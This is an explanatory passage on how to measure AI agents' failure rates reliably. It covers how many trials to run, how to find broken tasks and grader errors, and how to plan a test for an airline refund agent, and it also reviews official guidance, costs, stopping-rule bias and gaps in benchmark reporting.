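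The set also needs cases in which the agent should not act. When Anthropic tested web search in its Claude app, it included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. Testing only the first kind might have led to an agent that searches for almost everything. Similarly, testing a refund agent only on valid claims might lead to one that pays every claim.

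Each trial should start from a clean environment, so that leftover files or exhausted memory don't make several trials fail for the same reason.

Anthropic advises suspecting a broken task when a leading model never passes it. This makes sense because an agent will usually pass a hard but valid task now and then, while a wrong answer key causes every correct attempt to be marked as a failure. A hundred failures in a hundred trials put the success rate below 3 per cent, which is odd for an agent that handles similar tasks well.

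Low scores can have the same cause. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 per cent on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research results. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…, that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some results depended on chance, so nobody could reproduce them exactly. After repairs and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95 per cent. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the rise came from the scaffold.

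A success rate of zero is still only a reason to investigate, since some tasks are beyond current agents. If the grader accepts the reference solution and an expert can reach it from the instruction alone, the agent probably caused the failures. Looking only for zero success rates also misses tasks that are too easy to pass, so evaluators need to read transcripts of successful trials too. Anthropic's engineers read transcripts regularly and don't take a score at face value until someone has done so.

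Once an agent passes a task nearly every time, developers can move it to a *regression set*, which they rerun after each change to check that nothing has broken. Anthropic expects scores close to 100 per cent on these sets. But an agent that passes each of 50 tasks 99 per cent of the time will fail at least one in about 40 per cent of runs of the full set. Developers should therefore repeat a newly failed task a few times before concluding that the latest change caused the failure.

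### What official guidance adds

NIST's January 2026 draft, AI 800-2, is voluntary guidance for organisations that run automated benchmarks on language models and agents. It presents the number of trials per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers from the reliability study argue that repeated runs should instead be a basic requirement, because a single run can't distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks from one that fails different tasks each time.

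The Princeton researchers are asking NIST to adopt their own framework, but their argument holds for an airline that wants to know which requests it can leave to the agent. When estimating an average failure rate, however, adding new tasks usually helps more than repeating the same ones, so one trial per task can be the right choice. In its February report on statistical models, NIST asks evaluators to state their assumptions and to say whether they are estimating accuracy on the benchmark's own tasks or on similar ones.

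*Best Practice* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The network leaves agent tests out of the document's scope but notes that many of the practices apply to them. It recommends several trials per item, a small run before the full one, and a *power analysis*, which calculates how large a test must be to detect a given difference. It also treats *preregistration*, agreeing on the experiments before testing the model, as best practice.

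The network's most specific advice is to use separate tasks for adjusting prompts and settings and for producing the final result. It suggests 2 to 5 items for exploration, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the reported score. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb, but they work badly for a small set. An evaluator with 50 tasks would report on only 10 to 15 of them, and even if the agent passed all 15, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 18 per cent. The network also doesn't say which practices matter most for an evaluator who lacks the resources for all of them.

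The EU's AI Act is no more specific. Article 55 requires providers of the general-purpose models it covers to use standardised, state-of-the-art evaluation protocols but, as El Filali and Bedar point out, doesn't say what those are. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, an August 2026 draft that covers agents, gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own tests. An airline therefore still has to work out for itself how many trials to run.

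### A plan for the refund agent

Suppose an airline will let its agent work alone if the agent fails on fewer than 2 per cent of routine requests. The airline first defines "routine", for example as any refund request from one customer about one booking. It also defines a failure as an incorrect final database state, a missing confirmation or a false statement to the customer. Then it draws requests at random from last month's records, leaving out any that the developers used to tune the agent.

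By the zero-failure formula, the airline needs to test 149 different requests once each, with no failures, to support the claim at 95 per cent confidence. An agent that fails 2 per cent of the time would get through all 149 only 4.9 per cent of the time.

Running a single request 149 times would support the claim only for that request. Suppose the agent mishandles every request from customers who split a payment across three methods, and these make up a tenth of all requests. It could still pass a simple card refund 149 times. A random sample of 149 requests would include about 15 of these requests.

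If the airline allows no failures, a good agent may not pass. The airline can allow one or two failures if it runs more requests. Under all three designs in the table, an agent that fails 2 per cent of the time has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing.

| Requests | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the agent fails 0.1% of the time | If it fails 0.5% | If it fails 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
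| 149 | 0 | 86% | 47% | 22% |
| 236 | 1 | 98% | 67% | 32% |
| 313 | 2 | over 99% | 79% | 39% |

If the airline expects a failure rate of about 0.5 per cent, the agent has only about an even chance of passing the smallest test, so the largest is worth the extra trials. The airline has to choose a design before the test begins, because if it picked the first, saw one failure and then switched to the second, an inadequate agent would have more than a 5 per cent chance of passing.

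One trial per request can't show whether the agent is consistent, so the airline also runs a smaller set of 20 requests ten times each. It picks complicated cases, past failures and several requests that the agent should refuse. Ten runs will almost certainly expose a request that the agent gets wrong half the time, and have a 65 per cent chance of exposing one that it gets wrong one time in ten. If all ten runs of a request fail, the airline checks the task before blaming the agent. It keeps these 200 trials out of the 2 per cent calculation because it chose the requests for their difficulty.

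Finally, people have to check the grader. If the agent passes all 149 requests and a refund specialist checks 50 of those passes and confirms them all, as many as seven of the other 99 could be false passes without making this result surprising. Seven failures in 149 is 4.7 per cent. The 2 per cent claim depends on every verdict, so the specialist should check all 149. For the repeated set, a sample is enough, say 40 passes and up to 40 fails spread over the 20 requests. The sample must include both, because correcting only the false fails would make the agent look better than it is. The specialist should also judge each trial before seeing the grader's verdict.

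### What the trials cost

The plan needs 349 trials. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) describes 156 runs on command-line tasks that cost about $115 at list prices, or 74 cents each. At that price, the airline would pay about $260 for its trials. If the specialist needs ten minutes per transcript and earns $50 an hour, establishing the ground truth for 229 of them would take 38 hours and cost about $1,900, roughly seven times as much as running the trials.

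Repeated trials are expensive on large benchmarks. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) puts the cost of a full run of SWE-bench, WebArena or OSWorld at thousands of dollars per model. Detecting a two-point improvement between two agents on SWE-bench Verified takes nine runs of each, which would multiply that cost by 18.

Repeated trials take even more computation for methods that improve an agent automatically, because each independent run repeats the whole improvement process. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) calculated how many runs would be needed to confirm the margins that nine papers reported for such methods. The median margin of 3.4 points would require from 5 runs per method on a spreadsheet benchmark to 23 on Terminal-Bench. A margin of 1.2 points would require from 33 to 181 runs.

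A low price per trial can also mislead a buyer. Kundu and Milletarì note that the agent with the cheapest successful attempt is not necessarily the cheapest way to complete a task dependably. Suppose one agent costs 5 cents a trial and succeeds half the time, while another costs 20 cents and always succeeds. The first costs 10 cents per success, half as much as the second, but it is the better buy only for work like factoring, where failures are easy to recognise and do no harm.

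### Running only part of a benchmark

Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, examined whether evaluators could save money by running fewer tasks. Huang took published results for each task, revealed them in many random orders, and checked when a partial run led to the same conclusion about two agents as the full benchmark. Huang counted a share of the tasks as sufficient if it kept wrong conclusions to 5 per cent in each direction, nearly always covered the benchmark's different parts, and left at most a quarter of comparisons undecided.

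On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app use, 15 per cent of the tasks were enough to tell just which agent scored higher. τ-bench needed 25 per cent and SWE-bench Verified needed 90 per cent. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of 300 tasks, even 95 per cent was not enough.

The high figures come partly from Huang's coverage rule, which requires tasks from every software project in roughly the right proportion. With a quarter of SWE-bench Verified, or 125 tasks, 94 per cent of comparisons were still undecided, even though the agents in 54 of the 78 pairs were more than 10 points apart, a gap that 125 tasks would often reveal. When Huang relaxed the rule by one task per project, 75 per cent of SWE-bench Lite was enough. An evaluator who cares less about covering every project could therefore stop sooner.

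When the tasks in *τ-bench* were run from cheapest to most expensive, the first quarter cost only 11.5 per cent as much as the full set. But that quarter never covered the service areas in the required proportions, and its results sometimes favoured the wrong agent.

Huang uses agreement with the full benchmark as the standard, but the full benchmark has only one pass or fail result per task. The study therefore doesn't show how often a second full run would have produced a different winner.

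### Stopping at a good result

Deciding when to stop running trials by looking at the results can bias the measured success rate. Suppose a developer runs an agent until its first success and then reports the share of trials that succeeded. For an agent that succeeds half the time, the reported rate would average 69 per cent, because half of these tests would end after one trial, with a reported rate of 100 per cent. For an agent that succeeds 20 per cent of the time, it would average 40 per cent.

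Publishing the best of several full runs has a similar effect. In the Stockholm experiment, coding agents' scores typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. With that much variation, the best of five runs will be about 1.7 points above the agent's average. That gap is nearly as large as many improvements that developers announce.

Repeated significance tests can also produce false winners. Suppose two agents are equally good, and an evaluator tests the difference between them at the 5 per cent level after each of ten equal batches of trials, stopping as soon as the difference is significant. The evaluator will announce a winner about 19 per cent of the time. Evaluators who want to check results as they come in can use *confidence sequences*, which are intervals that stay valid however often one looks. They are wider than ordinary intervals for the same number of trials.

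The airline can stop the test at the first failure if its plan allows none, because the agent can no longer pass. If the airline then fixes the agent, it has to start a new test with new requests rather than continue the old count, and it should report how many versions it has tested. If five versions in a row each fail exactly 2 per cent of the time, there is a 22 per cent chance that at least one passes.

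### What papers and developers disclose

Readers often can't tell how many trials a published score is based on. Mustahsan and colleagues note that many benchmarks report a single run per agent with no measure of uncertainty. *FlyAOC* (2026), a benchmark on cataloguing fruit-fly research, lists SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld as influential benchmarks that report scores without confidence intervals, and attributes the practice to cost. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) answers "No" to the checklist question on error bars and explains that extra runs would have cost too much. Jarmak admits to reporting scores to three decimal places in an experiment with no repeated runs.

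Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi audited twelve benchmark papers, scoring each from 0 to 1 on how fully it described its evaluation. They began after finding two scores for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified that differed by about ten points, and they couldn't work out which to trust after an afternoon of reading. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older question-and-answer or programming tests averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the agents, and only two described the model settings and the number of attempts per task well enough for full marks. One person did all the scoring, so individual marks are debatable. The auditors found omissions but no false statements, and they suggest that testing software should record these details automatically.

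In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined a much larger collection of about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. They grouped the results by model, benchmark and measure, and found that 96.5 per cent of the combinations lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, usually the temperature or the output length limit. Results for agent benchmarks never included the evaluation plan or the limits on the agent. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both tested the same model, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, and the outside evaluators' entries contained 16.6 per cent of them.

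These figures cover only what reached the databases, and some of the missing details may appear in the original reports. Reuel and colleagues didn't include the number of runs among the basic settings they checked for, so a result could meet their minimum without reporting it. They also found that 98.2 per cent of the pairings of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Where several organisations had published comparable scores, the scores differed by more than the study's 5 per cent threshold in about half of the cases. With so little information about the set-ups, readers can't tell how much of that difference is chance.

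*SpatialBench* (2025), which tests agents on biological data, is an example of fuller reporting. It ran nine configurations three times on each of 146 tasks, for 3,942 attempts. For each configuration, it averages the three results on each task, then calculates a confidence interval from the 146 averages. This avoids treating the 438 trials as independent.

### What a trustworthy report states

The reporting part of the Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers the design of the benchmark. A reader who wants to rely on a failure rate also needs to know:

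- the exact model, scaffold, settings and resource limits, the dates of the runs, and which model played the customer, if one did
- where the tasks came from, how the evaluator selected them, and which ones the evaluator removed and why
- what counted as a failure, what graded the trials, and how often an audit of both passes and fails found the grader wrong
- the number of trials per task, the stopping rule, and whether the evaluator fixed both in advance
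- every run and every version tested, including crashed trials and how the evaluator counted them
- the failure rate with its confidence interval, and whether that interval applies to these tasks alone or to similar ones too
- the results for each task, so that readers can see which tasks the agent passed always, sometimes or never
- the cost per trial, and where to find the transcripts
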